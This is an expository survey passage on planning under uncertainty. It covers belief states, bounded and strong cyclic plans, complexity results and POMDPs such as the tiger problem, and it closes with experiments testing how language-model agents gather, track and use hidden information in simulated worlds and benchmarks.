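*On the Limits of Planning over Belief States under Strict Uncertainty* (Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2006) shows that a better logic or planning language would not help, because its argument assumes very little about either. It assumes only a set of belief states, a finite list of actions, and a record of which belief states each action may lead to. Each action may have only finitely many possible results in a given belief state. A plan is anything that picks the next action from the current belief state and the plan's own memory, which may be infinite.

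They call a plan *adequate* if it works from the initial belief state. A plan that prescribes stopping works if the agent believes that the goal holds. A plan that prescribes an action works if the rest of the plan works from every belief state that the action may lead to. As before, a plan counts as working only if these conditions establish that it does. They prove that every adequate plan is bounded.

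The proof uses König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree has an endless branch if each of its nodes has only finitely many children. The root of such a tree has infinitely many nodes below it. Those nodes are shared among finitely many children, so at least one child must also have infinitely many nodes below it. The same argument applies to that child, and repeating it at each level traces a branch that never ends.

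Now take a plan with no maximum number of steps, and draw a tree of every course it might take through the belief states:

1. The tree is infinite, because a finite tree would have a longest branch and so a maximum number of steps.
2. Each node has finitely many children, because each action has finitely many possible results.
3. By König's lemma, the tree has an endless branch.
4. On that branch the plan never stops at the goal. But a plan is adequate only if every branch ends at the goal, so this plan isn't adequate.

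In the chop-and-look plan, the endless branch alternates between states in which the agent knows the tree is up and states in which it doesn't know whether the tree is up.

Step 2 matters because an adequate plan may have no maximum length when sensing has infinitely many possible results. If the agent could read the exact number of chops needed from a gauge on the trunk, the first reading could be any of infinitely many numbers, each followed by a branch of a different length. Every branch would end, so the plan would be adequate, but there would be no maximum branch length. The theorem applies to the agent at the tree because its look has only two possible results.

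### One real world at a time

Sardina and colleagues conclude from the theorem that adequacy is the wrong standard for a plan. If it were the right standard, nobody could fell a tree without first knowing a limit on the number of chops, but the chop-and-look plan fells every tree in the example.

The definition is wrong because, at each look, it considers a sensing result from any world that the agent still thinks possible. The first "up" might come from a tree that needed two chops and the second from a tree that needed three. There is always a thicker possible tree that would still be up, so the fall can be put off forever. A real agent chops only one tree, and all its sensing results come from that tree.

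The repaired definition therefore tests a plan separately in each world in the agent's initial belief state. In each run, all sensing results come from that world as the agent's actions change it. The plan passes if every run ends with the agent knowing that the goal holds.

The chop-and-look plan now passes. It takes two actions if the tree needs one chop, four if it needs two, and so on. There are infinitely many possible runs and no longest one, but every run ends, just as every whole number is finite even though there is no largest.

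For bounded plans, Sardina and colleagues prove that the two standards agree. Planning software that looks only for bounded plans can therefore use the step-by-step standard and get the same results. The 2004 paper accepts that standard as a way to build such software, but not as a definition of what an agent knows how to do.

Judging an agent world by world can also give the wrong result, as the longer version of the 2004 paper illustrates with two doors. If the choice of door can vary with the world, the windowless agent wrongly passes in both worlds. The test must therefore fix the agent's strategy before going through the worlds, as Can does.

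### The steel lamp post

Sardina and colleagues' standard accepts some unbounded plans, so they check that it doesn't accept too many. They add one more world to the agent's initial belief state. In this world the "tree" is a steel lamp post, so chopping has no effect on it and every look shows that it is up.

No plan works now, because the post in the lamp-post world stays up whatever the agent does, and the run there never reaches the goal. This follows immediately from the world-by-world standard.

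The belief states give no sign of the change. In the original problem there are only three:

- The agent knows that the tree is up (worlds 1, 2, 3, …).
- It doesn't know whether the tree is up (worlds 0, 1, 2, …).
- It knows that the tree is down (world 0).

With the lamp post, there are still three belief states. The first two include the lamp-post world, and every action leads from one belief state to another exactly as before. A diagram of only the belief states and the moves between them therefore doesn't show whether the problem has an easy solution or none, so no test of a plan that uses only this diagram can get both cases right.

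The reason is that the agent's beliefs don't record progress. After a thousand chops and a thousand looks, an agent at a very thick tree has the same belief state as when it started, even though a thousand fewer chops remain. An agent at the lamp post also returns to its initial belief state after every look, but it has made no progress.

A limit of a thousand chops will stop an agent that is chopping at a lamp post, but it will also stop one whose tree needed one more chop. A language model that repairs a program until its tests pass can face the same problem. The tests may still be failing because the program needs two more repairs, or because one of them is faulty and no correct program could pass it. If a tester allows the model only a fixed number of steps, a failure at the limit doesn't show which is the cause.

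Beliefs do record progress if the agent knows a limit on the number of chops. Suppose it knows that the tree needs at most three. It starts with three possible worlds, in which the tree needs 1, 2 or 3 more chops. If the tree is still up after one chop, only worlds 1 and 2 remain, and if it is still up after two, only world 1 remains. The third chop must then bring the tree down, so the agent doesn't need to look again. This gives six belief states, including those between a chop and the look that follows. In general, a limit of n chops gives 2n belief states, so a limit of a thousand gives two thousand, while the problem with no limit has three. The extra states track the maximum number of chops remaining, which falls as the agent works.

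| What the agent may be facing | Belief states | Does chop-and-look pass step by step? | Does it pass world by world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree that needs at most n chops | 2n | Yes | Yes |
| A tree that needs any finite number | 3 | No | Yes |
| Such a tree, or a steel lamp post | 3 | No | No |

Under a more lenient standard, the *strong cyclic plan*, the agent only has to always stay on a path that could lead to the goal. Sardina and colleagues note that the same plan would meet this standard, with the same guarantee, for both the tree and the lamp post.

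The world-by-world standard is as strict as Can, so an agent doesn't count as able to fell even a thin wooden tree if it can't rule out that the tree is a steel lamp post. Most people would pick up the axe anyway, because the tree is unlikely to be steel.

### What probabilities would add

That ordinary reasoning is unavailable here because all these results assume *strict uncertainty*, meaning that the agent knows which worlds are possible but not how likely each one is. Sardina and colleagues claim nothing for cases where probabilities are available. They suspect that one could then judge even the chop-and-look plan from belief states alone, but they left this for later work.

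A small calculation makes the suspicion plausible. Suppose each chop has an even chance of felling the tree. The chance that the tree is still up after ten chops is 1 in 1,024, and it halves with every further chop. The endless branch is still in the diagram, but its probability is zero, so a definition could safely ignore it. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance at the start that the tree is actually a lamp post. After ten failed chops, the probability that it is a lamp post has risen to about 91%. The agent's beliefs now change with each look, which gives it a reason to stop.

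Probabilities also bring difficulties, especially when actions have random effects. Belle and Levesque's *Foundations for Generalized Planning in Unbounded Stochastic Domains* (2016) gives the example of an agent that flips a coin until it lands tails. The starting world no longer determines the run, because the coin may land heads any number of times. For such cases, Belle and Levesque separate three questions that have a single answer when nothing is random: whether every run can still come to an end, whether there is a maximum length, and whether every run that ends does so at the goal.

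They also show that a plan can finish with probability 1 and still fail in a possible world. In their example, an action picks a tree at random from a continuous range labelled 0 to 1, and only the tree labelled exactly 0 is steel. The probability of picking exactly 0 is zero, so chop-and-look finishes with probability 1. But picking the steel tree is still possible, and the plan would then never end, so it fails by the strict standard. This failure seems unimportant in practice.

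Sometimes no plan is nearly certain to succeed. Belle describes an agent that walks along the handrail of a bridge and has a 10% chance of falling into the river at every step, with no way to climb out. If the crossing takes ten steps, the agent succeeds about 35% of the time, and no plan can do better. Reporting the 35% is more informative than calling the agent "unable" to cross.

### One plan for infinitely many worlds

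Without probabilities, belief states can still be enough if something else supplies the missing information, and *Imperfect-Information Games and Generalized Planning* (De Giacomo, Murano and colleagues, 2016) shows what can supply it. *Generalized planning* is the search for one plan that works in many worlds, possibly infinitely many. The paper treats this search as a game between the agent and its environment. In the tree example, the environment secretly chooses how many chops the tree needs. The agent then acts using only what it has observed, and wins if it fells the tree and puts the axe away.

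The agent has a winning strategy in this game, which is to chop and look until the tree is down and then store the axe. A standard way to solve games with hidden information is to replace the hidden worlds with belief states, so that nothing in the new game is hidden. This method fails here because the environment in the new game may answer "up" after every look, forever, so the agent can no longer be sure of winning.

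De Giacomo and colleagues keep the belief states but count a sequence of play only if it matches some possible play of the original game. In the tree problem, this means the answer to a look can be "up" only finitely many times. They prove that the agent can win this restricted game exactly when it can win the original one. The tree problem, which has infinitely many worlds, thus becomes a game with five belief states and one rule about endless play. Existing algorithms can solve this game.

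The restriction excludes endless answers of "up", which belief states alone cannot exclude. But if the agent may be facing a lamp post, those answers are a possible play of the original game, so the restriction no longer excludes them and the agent has no winning strategy. If there are only finitely many starting worlds and each action has finitely many outcomes, König's lemma shows that the restriction is unnecessary. This is why belief states were enough for a tree that needs at most n chops.

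Someone still has to work out which endless plays are impossible. This is easy for the tree, but De Giacomo and colleagues point out that no algorithm can turn every problem with infinitely many worlds into one that a computer can solve. They give a method for one family of these problems, in which the world includes a stack of items that can grow without limit and the agent can always see the whole stack. If the stack is hidden, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent has a winning strategy.

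## Computing plans that branch on what is sensed

A *contingent planner* is a program that searches for a plan by working through the agent's belief states. It can do this when there are finitely many possible starting worlds and each action has finitely many outcomes. Its input describes those worlds, the goal, and what each action may change or reveal. It outputs a contingent plan or reports that none exists.

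Suppose there are three doors, with a treasure behind one and monsters behind the other two, and that doors 1 and 2 have windows. The agent's belief state is {w₁, w₂, w₃}, where wᵢ is the world with the treasure behind door i. To predict how an action would change this belief state, the planner first replaces each world with the worlds the action could turn it into. Looking doesn't change the world, so for that action the set stays the same. The planner then groups the worlds by what the agent would observe in each, which gives one new belief state per possible observation. Looking through window 1 leads to {w₁} if the agent sees the treasure and to {w₂, w₃} if it sees a monster.

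The planner uses these updates to search a tree in which the agent and the world take turns. The agent picks the actions, so at its turns the planner needs only one choice that works. The world picks the sensing results, so at its turns the planner needs an answer to every result. Programmers call this an AND-OR search, and Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Nondeterministic Models*, a textbook chapter, still present it as a main technique. In the example, it runs as follows:

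1. From {w₁, w₂, w₃}, each door leads to a monster in two of the three worlds, so the planner rejects all three doors.
2. A look through window 1 leads to {w₁} or {w₂, w₃}, and the planner must solve both.
3. From {w₁}, door 1 works.
4. From {w₂, w₃}, no door works in both worlds, but a look through window 2 separates them, and each then has a door that works.

The finished plan has three branches and takes at most two looks and one step through a door.

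### When a fixed plan is enough

Some problems with hidden facts need no sensing. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, use a standard puzzle in which one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms the bomb. An agent that can't tell the packages apart can dunk both. A fixed plan like this, which works in every possible world, is called a *conformant* plan. Similarly, sterilising an instrument may be easier than finding out whether it is already sterile.

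Dunking both packages no longer works if the first dunk clogs the toilet, so the agent has to find out which package holds the bomb. The planner can detect this only by checking each action in every possible world. Dunking package 1 disarms the bomb if the bomb is in it, but otherwise just clogs the toilet, and an agent that can't sense has no way to dunk package 1 only in the world where that helps. The original puzzle can be solved without sensing, so hiding a fact from an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent will have to look for it.

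### How branches multiply

Suppose a panel has n lamps, each on or off independently of the others. Their pattern, read as a binary number, gives the number of the only locker, out of 2ⁿ, that contains a spare part. Opening a wrong locker seals the rest. A plan written as a tree therefore needs a separate branch for every pattern, which means over a billion branches for 30 lamps.

A plan needs fewer branches when they can rejoin. If the task is only to switch off every lamp that is on, the agent can deal with lamp 1 and then move on to lamp 2, whatever lamp 1 showed. With n lamps there are still 2ⁿ possible runs, but the plan needs only n checks. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) points out that plans with shared parts can express the same behaviour as trees in far less space. Even the locker problem has a one-line solution: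 "read the lamps as a binary number and open that locker". A person would probably think of this at once, but a planner that builds its plan branch by branch would never produce it.

Designers can also shorten the search by giving the planner ready-made routines. *On planning with programs that sense* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) gives the example of an agent that spray-paints an object, looks at the result, and uses a brush if the object is badly painted. The paper's method turns this routine into a single action whose effect is that the object is well painted, so the planner no longer has to work out that the agent should look and then branch. The method also records that, if the object wasn't well painted beforehand, the agent will know afterwards whether the spray gun works.

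### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Planners differ in how much they guarantee. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan:

- A *weak* plan has some chance of reaching the goal.
- A *strong* plan is guaranteed to reach it.
- A *strong cyclic* plan may repeat steps, but it always still has a possibility of ending, and if it ends, it ends at the goal.

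Going through door 1 without looking is a weak plan, and looking first is a strong one. *Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning* (Baral, Eiter and Zhao, 2005) gives an example of the third kind, a strong cyclic plan. The example has four states: a start, a middle, a goal and a trap. Action x leads from the start to the middle, and from the middle either to the goal or back to the start. Action y leads from the start or the middle to the trap, which has no way out. The plan "always do x" is strong cyclic because it avoids the trap, so the agent can always still reach the goal. No strong plan exists, because x might return the agent to the start every time and y leads to the trap.

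These definitions assume that the agent can see which state it is in. A planner for hidden facts can apply them to belief states instead, but loops then need care. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* describe a strong cyclic solution as one in which every *fair* run reaches the goal. A run is fair if any result that keeps being possible eventually happens. This is a reasonable assumption for tossing a die until it shows a six, an example given in Rintanen (2004), *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*. The chance of no six in 25 tosses is only about 1%.

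The assumption is wrong for the steel lamp post, where "keep chopping" counts as a strong cyclic plan even though the post will never fall. A program that keeps requesting a web page can't determine whether the assumption holds. If the server is busy, each retry has a chance of succeeding, but if the page doesn't exist, every retry will fail.

### Planning every branch or replanning on the way

An agent that plans for every possible reading computes many branches it will never use. In the locker problem with ten lamps, it needs 1,024 branches, but each run follows only one. The agent can instead plan for the results it expects, watch what happens, and plan again when something else occurs.

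Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez do this with a household robot in *Pre-image backchaining in belief space for mobile manipulation*. Their planner works as if the robot could choose an action's outcome, but assigns higher costs to unlikely outcomes. If an action costs c and has the desired result with probability p, the planner assigns that result a cost of c/p, which is the average cost of repeating the action until it works. For example, an action that costs 1 and works a quarter of the time is given a cost of 4. After each physical action, the robot updates its belief state and checks whether the rest of its plan still applies.

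In one task, the robot had to pick up a box. The planner required at least three good sightings of the box since the robot's base last moved, because moving the base makes the robot's estimates of where things are unreliable. Partway through, the robot found that the space its arm had to pass through wasn't clear. Nobody had to write a branch for this in advance, because the robot made a new plan at that point. It moved a soup can out of the way, drove to a new position, looked at the box again and picked it up.

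Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez state that their method keeps going until it reaches the goal, provided the goal is reachable from every state. A kitchen with movable soup cans nearly meets that condition, but the monster's door doesn't, and replanning can't help an agent that has already opened it. Bertoli, Cimatti and Traverso (2003), in *Interleaving Execution and Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, offer a weaker guarantee for agents with partial observability. Their agent always stops, either because it has reached the goal or because it can no longer find a plan to reach it. In exchange, it can solve problems that are too large for their planners to solve in advance.

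Language-model agents that choose each tool call after reading the last result also work this way. They don't have to compute a full tree, but they lose the chance to notice before acting that a step can't be undone. Smith and Weld recommend planning the branches in advance when sensing uses few resources and acting uses many or is dangerous.

### How hard the search can be

Rintanen's paper measures how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists that reaches the goal with probability 1. The task description uses n yes-or-no facts, such as "door 1 is locked", which can combine into 2ⁿ states of the world. A belief state is a set of these states, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible belief states. With ten facts, there are 1,024 states, and the number of possible belief states has 309 digits.

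Computer scientists sort problems into classes according to how the time or memory needed grows with the length of the description. The answer here depends on what the agent can observe and on whether its actions have predictable effects. The results below allow several possible starting states:

| What the agent observes | Predictable actions | Unpredictable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
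| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Some facts | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows polynomially, for example with the square or cube of n. Problems in EXP can be solved in exponential time, those in EXPSPACE with exponential memory, and those in 2-EXP in doubly exponential time, which grows like the number of belief states. In each case the planning problem is *complete* for its class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Any algorithm that is always right on the 2-EXP problem must therefore take more than exponential time on some tasks.

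According to Rintanen, the difficulty has two separate sources. When facts are hidden, the planner must work with sets of states, which exponentially increases the memory it needs. When actions are unpredictable, it must prepare for every result, so the search tree also branches on what each action might do. The bottom right entry in the table combines both. The table also shows that giving an agent sensors can make planning harder. An agent without sensors can achieve fewer tasks, but its planner only looks for a single sequence of actions, while a planner for an agent with sensors must allow for every reading they might produce.

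Predictable actions help because sensing then only divides up the original uncertainty. In the three-door problem, the first look split three worlds into groups of one and two, and the second split the group of two into single worlds. However the plan branches, its branches together never contain more worlds than there were at the start. Unpredictable actions can add new uncertainty after every step.

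Baral and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find strong cyclic plans in time polynomial in the number of states. The number of states is exponential in the number of facts, so a method that is fast by this measure may still be slow in practice.

### Asking for 90% instead of certainty

Finding a plan that works 90% of the time can be much harder than finding one that works with probability 1. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) prove this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* for agents that have only probabilistic information about the state of the world and no fixed limit on how long they may act. It is *undecidable* whether such an agent has a plan whose success probability exceeds a given threshold, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

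Rintanen explains the difference. If the plan must succeed with probability 1, the planner needs to know only which worlds are possible, and there are finitely many sets of possible worlds. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, such as 90%, the planner also needs the exact probabilities, and there are infinitely many ways to spread probability over even two worlds. A longer plan may also succeed slightly more often than a shorter one, and the planner can't determine from the threshold the plan length at which it can stop searching.

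The boundedness theorem limits which plans can meet a particular standard, whereas this result means that no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. The result depends on the agent having no deadline. If the agent has a deadline of twenty steps, there are finitely many plans, and a computer can in principle check them all. Most real tasks have some kind of deadline, so the practical obstacle is usually the number of plans to check rather than undecidability.

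### Beliefs with probabilities

The standard model for planning with probabilities and hidden facts is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by six ingredients:

- a set of states s of the world
- a set of actions a
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for doing a in s, which is negative if the action has a cost
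- a set of observations o
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can on average. Its belief state b gives a probability b(s) to each state. After doing a and observing o, it calculates a new belief state b′:

**b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)**

The sum over all states s is the probability that the action led to s′. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the last term, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. These are the planner's two stages from the three-door problem, with probabilities in place of sets.

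Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look the same. The agent is equally likely to start on any of those three. Moving east works 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that hits a wall stays where it is. After one move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are 10%, 45% and 45%. After a second such move, they are about 10%, 16% and 74%. Although the agent has seen only identical squares, it is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, because it would probably have reached the goal if it had started further west.

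The model has no special category for sensing actions. The best policy weighs what each action may reveal against what it costs.

### The tiger problem

Their best-known example again has two doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, and each arrangement is equally likely. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates which door the tiger is behind 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger placed at random.

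Opening a door immediately is worth (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45 on average. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. It is now 85% sure that the right-hand door is safe, but opening it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second reading agrees with the first, the probability that the tiger is on the left becomes

0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 97%

and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7.

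| What the agent has heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | −45 |
| Left | 85% | −6.5 |
| Left, right | 50% | −45 |
| Left, left | 97% | 6.7 |
| Left, left, left | 99.5% | 9.4 |

If the agent has only one action left, it should open a door when it is more than 90% sure the tiger is behind the other one, because the expected reward for opening is then higher than the −1 for listening. Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best policy over a long series of rounds is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This takes about 2.7 listens per round, and the agent gains about 4 per round after subtracting the penalty for listening.

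The agent should stop listening at a lead of two, even though a third agreeing reading would raise the value of opening from 6.7 to 9.4, because the game starts again after a door opens and more listening delays the next reward. If the game ended when a door opened, waiting for a lead of three would be better, with an average gain of about 5.2. How much an agent should find out before acting thus depends on what else it could do with the time. It also depends on how accurate the sensor is. If each reading is only 65% accurate, the agent should wait for a lead of five.

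Under the strict definition of ability, Can, no agent can get the reward, because no number of imperfect readings makes it certain where the tiger is. The probabilistic model instead produces a policy that opens the right door 97% of the time. If mistakes are worse than the model assumes, the designer can raise the penalty for them, and the agent will listen for longer.

### What the planner has to be told

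Kaelbling and colleagues state that their methods start from "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. In the tiger problem, this includes the accuracy of the agent's hearing and the assumption that its errors are independent. Listening again helps only if the readings can be wrong separately. Suppose instead that an echo in the building sometimes makes the tiger seem to be on the wrong side, and that it affects every reading in a round equally. The agent will then always hear the same side twice in a row. It will believe it has a 97% chance of being right when the chance is only 85%, and it will open a door and lose 6.5 on average, in addition to the 2 it lost by listening.

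A more basic problem arises when the agent observes something its model doesn't allow for. If the agent hears a telephone behind the left-hand door, and the model gives this a probability of zero, the update formula divides by zero and produces no belief state. *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) mentions the lack of probabilities as one reason to plan without them. But even a planner that uses only sets of worlds needs a list of each action's possible results, and nobody can supply that list for an agent on the open web. Researchers have paired language models with planners, but the planner's guarantees then hold only as far as the description it receives is correct.

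### Why worst-case hardness doesn't settle the matter

Planning with partial observability is 2-EXP-complete, but this doesn't mean that a language model that does a limited amount of computation per step must fail at it. The result applies to methods that must solve every possible task, while an agent only meets particular ones. Mechanics and doctors can also do only limited computation, and they find hidden faults every day.

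Rintanen's proof suggests that the hardest tasks are unusual. It uses planning problems that simulate a computer with an exponentially long memory. Each problem checks one memory cell without revealing which, so the plan must get every cell right. Few tasks in an office or a workshop have this structure, and many have features that make planning easier. *Locally Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Merlin, Parikh and colleagues, studies robots that see objects perfectly within the range of their sensors but not at all beyond it. A plan for such a robot has to pass through places from which the robot can see what it needs, which makes it much clearer where the planner should search.

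Finding a good policy can also be far harder than following one. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues' best exact method for solving POMDPs became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, though approximate methods gave a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states. Yet following the solution to the tiger problem only requires counting to two. A learned agent might pick up such a rule from examples, or from text by people who had worked it out, without searching a tree of belief states. It may also do well enough without the guarantee of success that Rintanen's problem requires.

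The hardness results rule out a learned agent that solves every such task in reasonable time. They are also a reason not to infer too much from success on small problems, since each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states and squares the number of possible belief states. An agent that succeeds with five hidden facts may be using a method that fails with ten, and only testing it with ten will show whether it does.

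## Experiments in small worlds with hidden facts

A language-model agent can fail a task that contains a hidden fact because it did not gather the fact, lost track of it, or had it and did not use it. In the two-doors example, the agent might walk past the window, forget what was behind the glass, or see the monster and go through its door anyway. These failures look much the same in an office, but in a small simulated world the experimenter decides what to hide, records every action, and can give the agent what it was missing to see whether it then succeeds.

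### Guessing the layout of a building

In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how far ahead an agent should plan when it can't see the whole map. They built 100 navigation problems, each with nine rooms on a grid. The agent knows which room it is in and which room contains a coin, but it must move around to learn which rooms connect. If it tries an impossible move, the simulator rejects the move and the agent stays where it is.

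A *conservative* agent plans only from what it has observed. It goes as far as an unexplored room, looks, and plans again. An *aggressive* agent guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin, and replans only when the simulator rejects a move. Some aggressive agents also received ten statistics about the layouts, for example that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of cases. The models were DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. When they wrote their own plans, their averages fell in these ranges:

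| Agent | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 0.0–0.1 | 4.2–4.5 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 99–100% | 2.6–3.1 | 3.6–4.1 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.5–1.6 | 2.5–2.6 |

Success rates don't distinguish the agents, because even a simple search program that uses no language model and always walks to the nearest unvisited room solved all 100 problems. The agents differ in how often they call the model and how often the simulator rejects their plans. With statistics, aggressive agents called the model about 40% less often than conservative ones, but the simulator rejected their plans more than once per problem.

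The 40% saving reflects both the aggressive strategy and the statistics, because Huang and colleagues gave no statistics to the conservative agents. Without statistics, aggressive agents saved only 3% to 19% of the calls. A conservative agent could have used the statistics just to decide which room to look in first, but nobody has tested how well that would work. A hybrid that starts aggressively and turns conservative after some failures did fairly well, with about one failed attempt and just under three calls per problem.

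Huang and colleagues also built 100 household problems based on a text simulation called ALFWorld. Each home has five rooms and 15 objects, and the agent has to move one object to another room without knowing where things are or how the rooms connect. The problems included no statistics, but the homes' contents were realistic, so a model could use common sense about where people keep things. DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B solved at least 98% of these problems when they wrote their own plans. Aggressive agents made about a third fewer calls, but again failed more often along the way.

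A rejected move does very little harm in these worlds, and it even works as a sensing action because the agent learns that there is no way through. An agent that guesses wrong at the two doors also learns something, but it meets the monster. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend aggressive planning where background knowledge is reliable and mistakes are easy to undo, and conservative planning for work such as automating a laboratory protocol. They haven't tested this advice outside the two simulations.

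### When models treat statistics as facts

In another version of the experiment, the model wrote a formal description of the building and a classical planner computed the route. Aggressive models often copied connections from the statistics into this description as if they had been observed, and did so more often when the connections were more probable. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treat statistics nearly as facts.

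Copying a likely connection isn't necessarily a mistake. The formal language can't express "83%", so a model that has to guess can only include the connection or leave it out. The control problems, where the model received the complete map, provide better evidence of mistakes. Statistics should have made no difference there, but they reduced DeepSeek-Flash's success rate from 100% to 94% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 98% to 91%. Most of the additional failures came from routes that contradicted the map. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate stayed at 83%.

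When the map was hidden, Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put a likely connection back into its description after observing that it didn't exist. In terms of belief states, it ruled out some worlds and then readmitted them because they were common. The other two models did not contradict their observations more often when they had statistics. Huang and colleagues computed all the statistics from the test problems, so they were accurate. False statistics would plausibly do harm, but the experiments didn't measure this.

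The formal descriptions also showed that DeepSeek-Flash sometimes lost track of the agent's location. With the complete map and the conservative method, it failed 31 of the 100 problems. In 30 of those, its description put the agent in the wrong room, typically because the model had copied the starting room instead of updating it. The planner then computed a route correctly, but from the room given in the description.

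### Experimenting before acting

The hidden fact can also be a rule about how the world works. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose controller adds the same error to every command. An agent will keep missing its target if it trusts the controller, but it can work out the error and correct for it by moving the arm to a few places and measuring where the arm ends up.

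Fang and Ke wrote a scaffold called InfoSeeker that makes this a separate stage. Before each attempt at the task, it prompts the model to plan actions that would test its assumptions, then to summarise the results, and only then to plan for the goal. They compared it with four other methods, including ReAct, a common scaffold in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Each task had a basic version and at least one version with a hidden complication. The table shows success rates within 100 steps for the complicated versions, with exploratory steps included in the count:

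| Task and hidden complication | Gemini 2.0 Flash, best other method | Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best other method | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, constant error | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Mobile robot, reversed controls | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Mixing paint, dirty container | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Mixing paint, wrong labels | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| One stack of blocks, unknown inventory | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
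| Several stacks, unknown inventory | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from the robot arm task with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With GPT-4o, the gain on the same task was only 10 points, and with several stacks of blocks InfoSeeker did worse than the best alternative. Still, most of the gains are large, which suggests that these models often failed because they didn't gather information. One of the other methods kept telling the mobile robot to go forward and then right, although every attempt sent it backward and then left.

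When Fang and Ke gave the other methods a warning about the uncertainty in the single-stack task, their success rates rose only to between 4% and 28%, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker in the same version of the task. They also tested InfoSeeker's parts separately and together. A plain planner solved 42% of these problems after 310 steps, and summarising its earlier attempts helped only a little. Adding the exploratory stage raised the success rate to 82%. With both exploration and summaries, the agent reached 72% in 135 steps, about half as many as it needed with exploration alone.

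Whether an agent looks first doesn't fully explain whether it succeeds. GPT-4o reached the target with the robot arm every time in the basic version, but failed 78% of the time in the other version, even though InfoSeeker prompted it to experiment. The success rate doesn't show why it failed. GPT-4o may have chosen uninformative experiments, miscalculated the error or forgotten to apply the correction.

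### Tracking the tiger

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) tried to isolate tracking by moving it from the model to a separate program. This program updates the probabilities after each observation and shows the model only the result, without the history. They tested it with GPT-4o on the tiger problem from the previous section, and compared it with an agent that saw only the latest reading and another that kept a written summary of its beliefs.

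Both comparison agents opened a door after a single reading in all 40 episodes, and each found the reward 32 times. The agent with the engine listened 1.45 more times on average and found the reward 38 times. These results are close to those expected from waiting until one side leads by two readings, which takes about 1.7 further readings on average and is right 97% of the time.

Chattopadhayay and Halder take this as evidence that an agent needs explicit probabilities rather than a belief stated in words. But the agent with the written summary took too few readings. It never had two to combine, so the experiment barely tested how well it tracks evidence. The engine seems to have helped by putting a number on the uncertainty, after which GPT-4o chose to listen again.

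A further test supports this reading by showing that GPT-4o used the probabilities sensibly even when they were useless. When the engine ignored every observation, so that the probabilities stayed at 50–50, the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes.

The samples are small. In a separate batch of 25 episodes, the agent with the working engine succeeded 21 times (84%), hardly better than the comparison agents. In a larger simulated domain with 64 hidden states, the three agents' average scores were too close to tell them apart. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the six comparison methods they had planned, and left out the usual agent that can read its whole history. Someone also has to give the engine a correct model of the environment, as with any POMDP planner.

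### Seeing useful information and ignoring it

An agent can also see the decisive fact and not change what it does. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested for this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) by planting complete solutions in three standard benchmarks. These environments are larger than a nine-room building, but the experimenters still know what they planted and whether the agent came across it. In the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email and calendars, it was a command documented as returning the complete solution to the task.

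| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6% |

The models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

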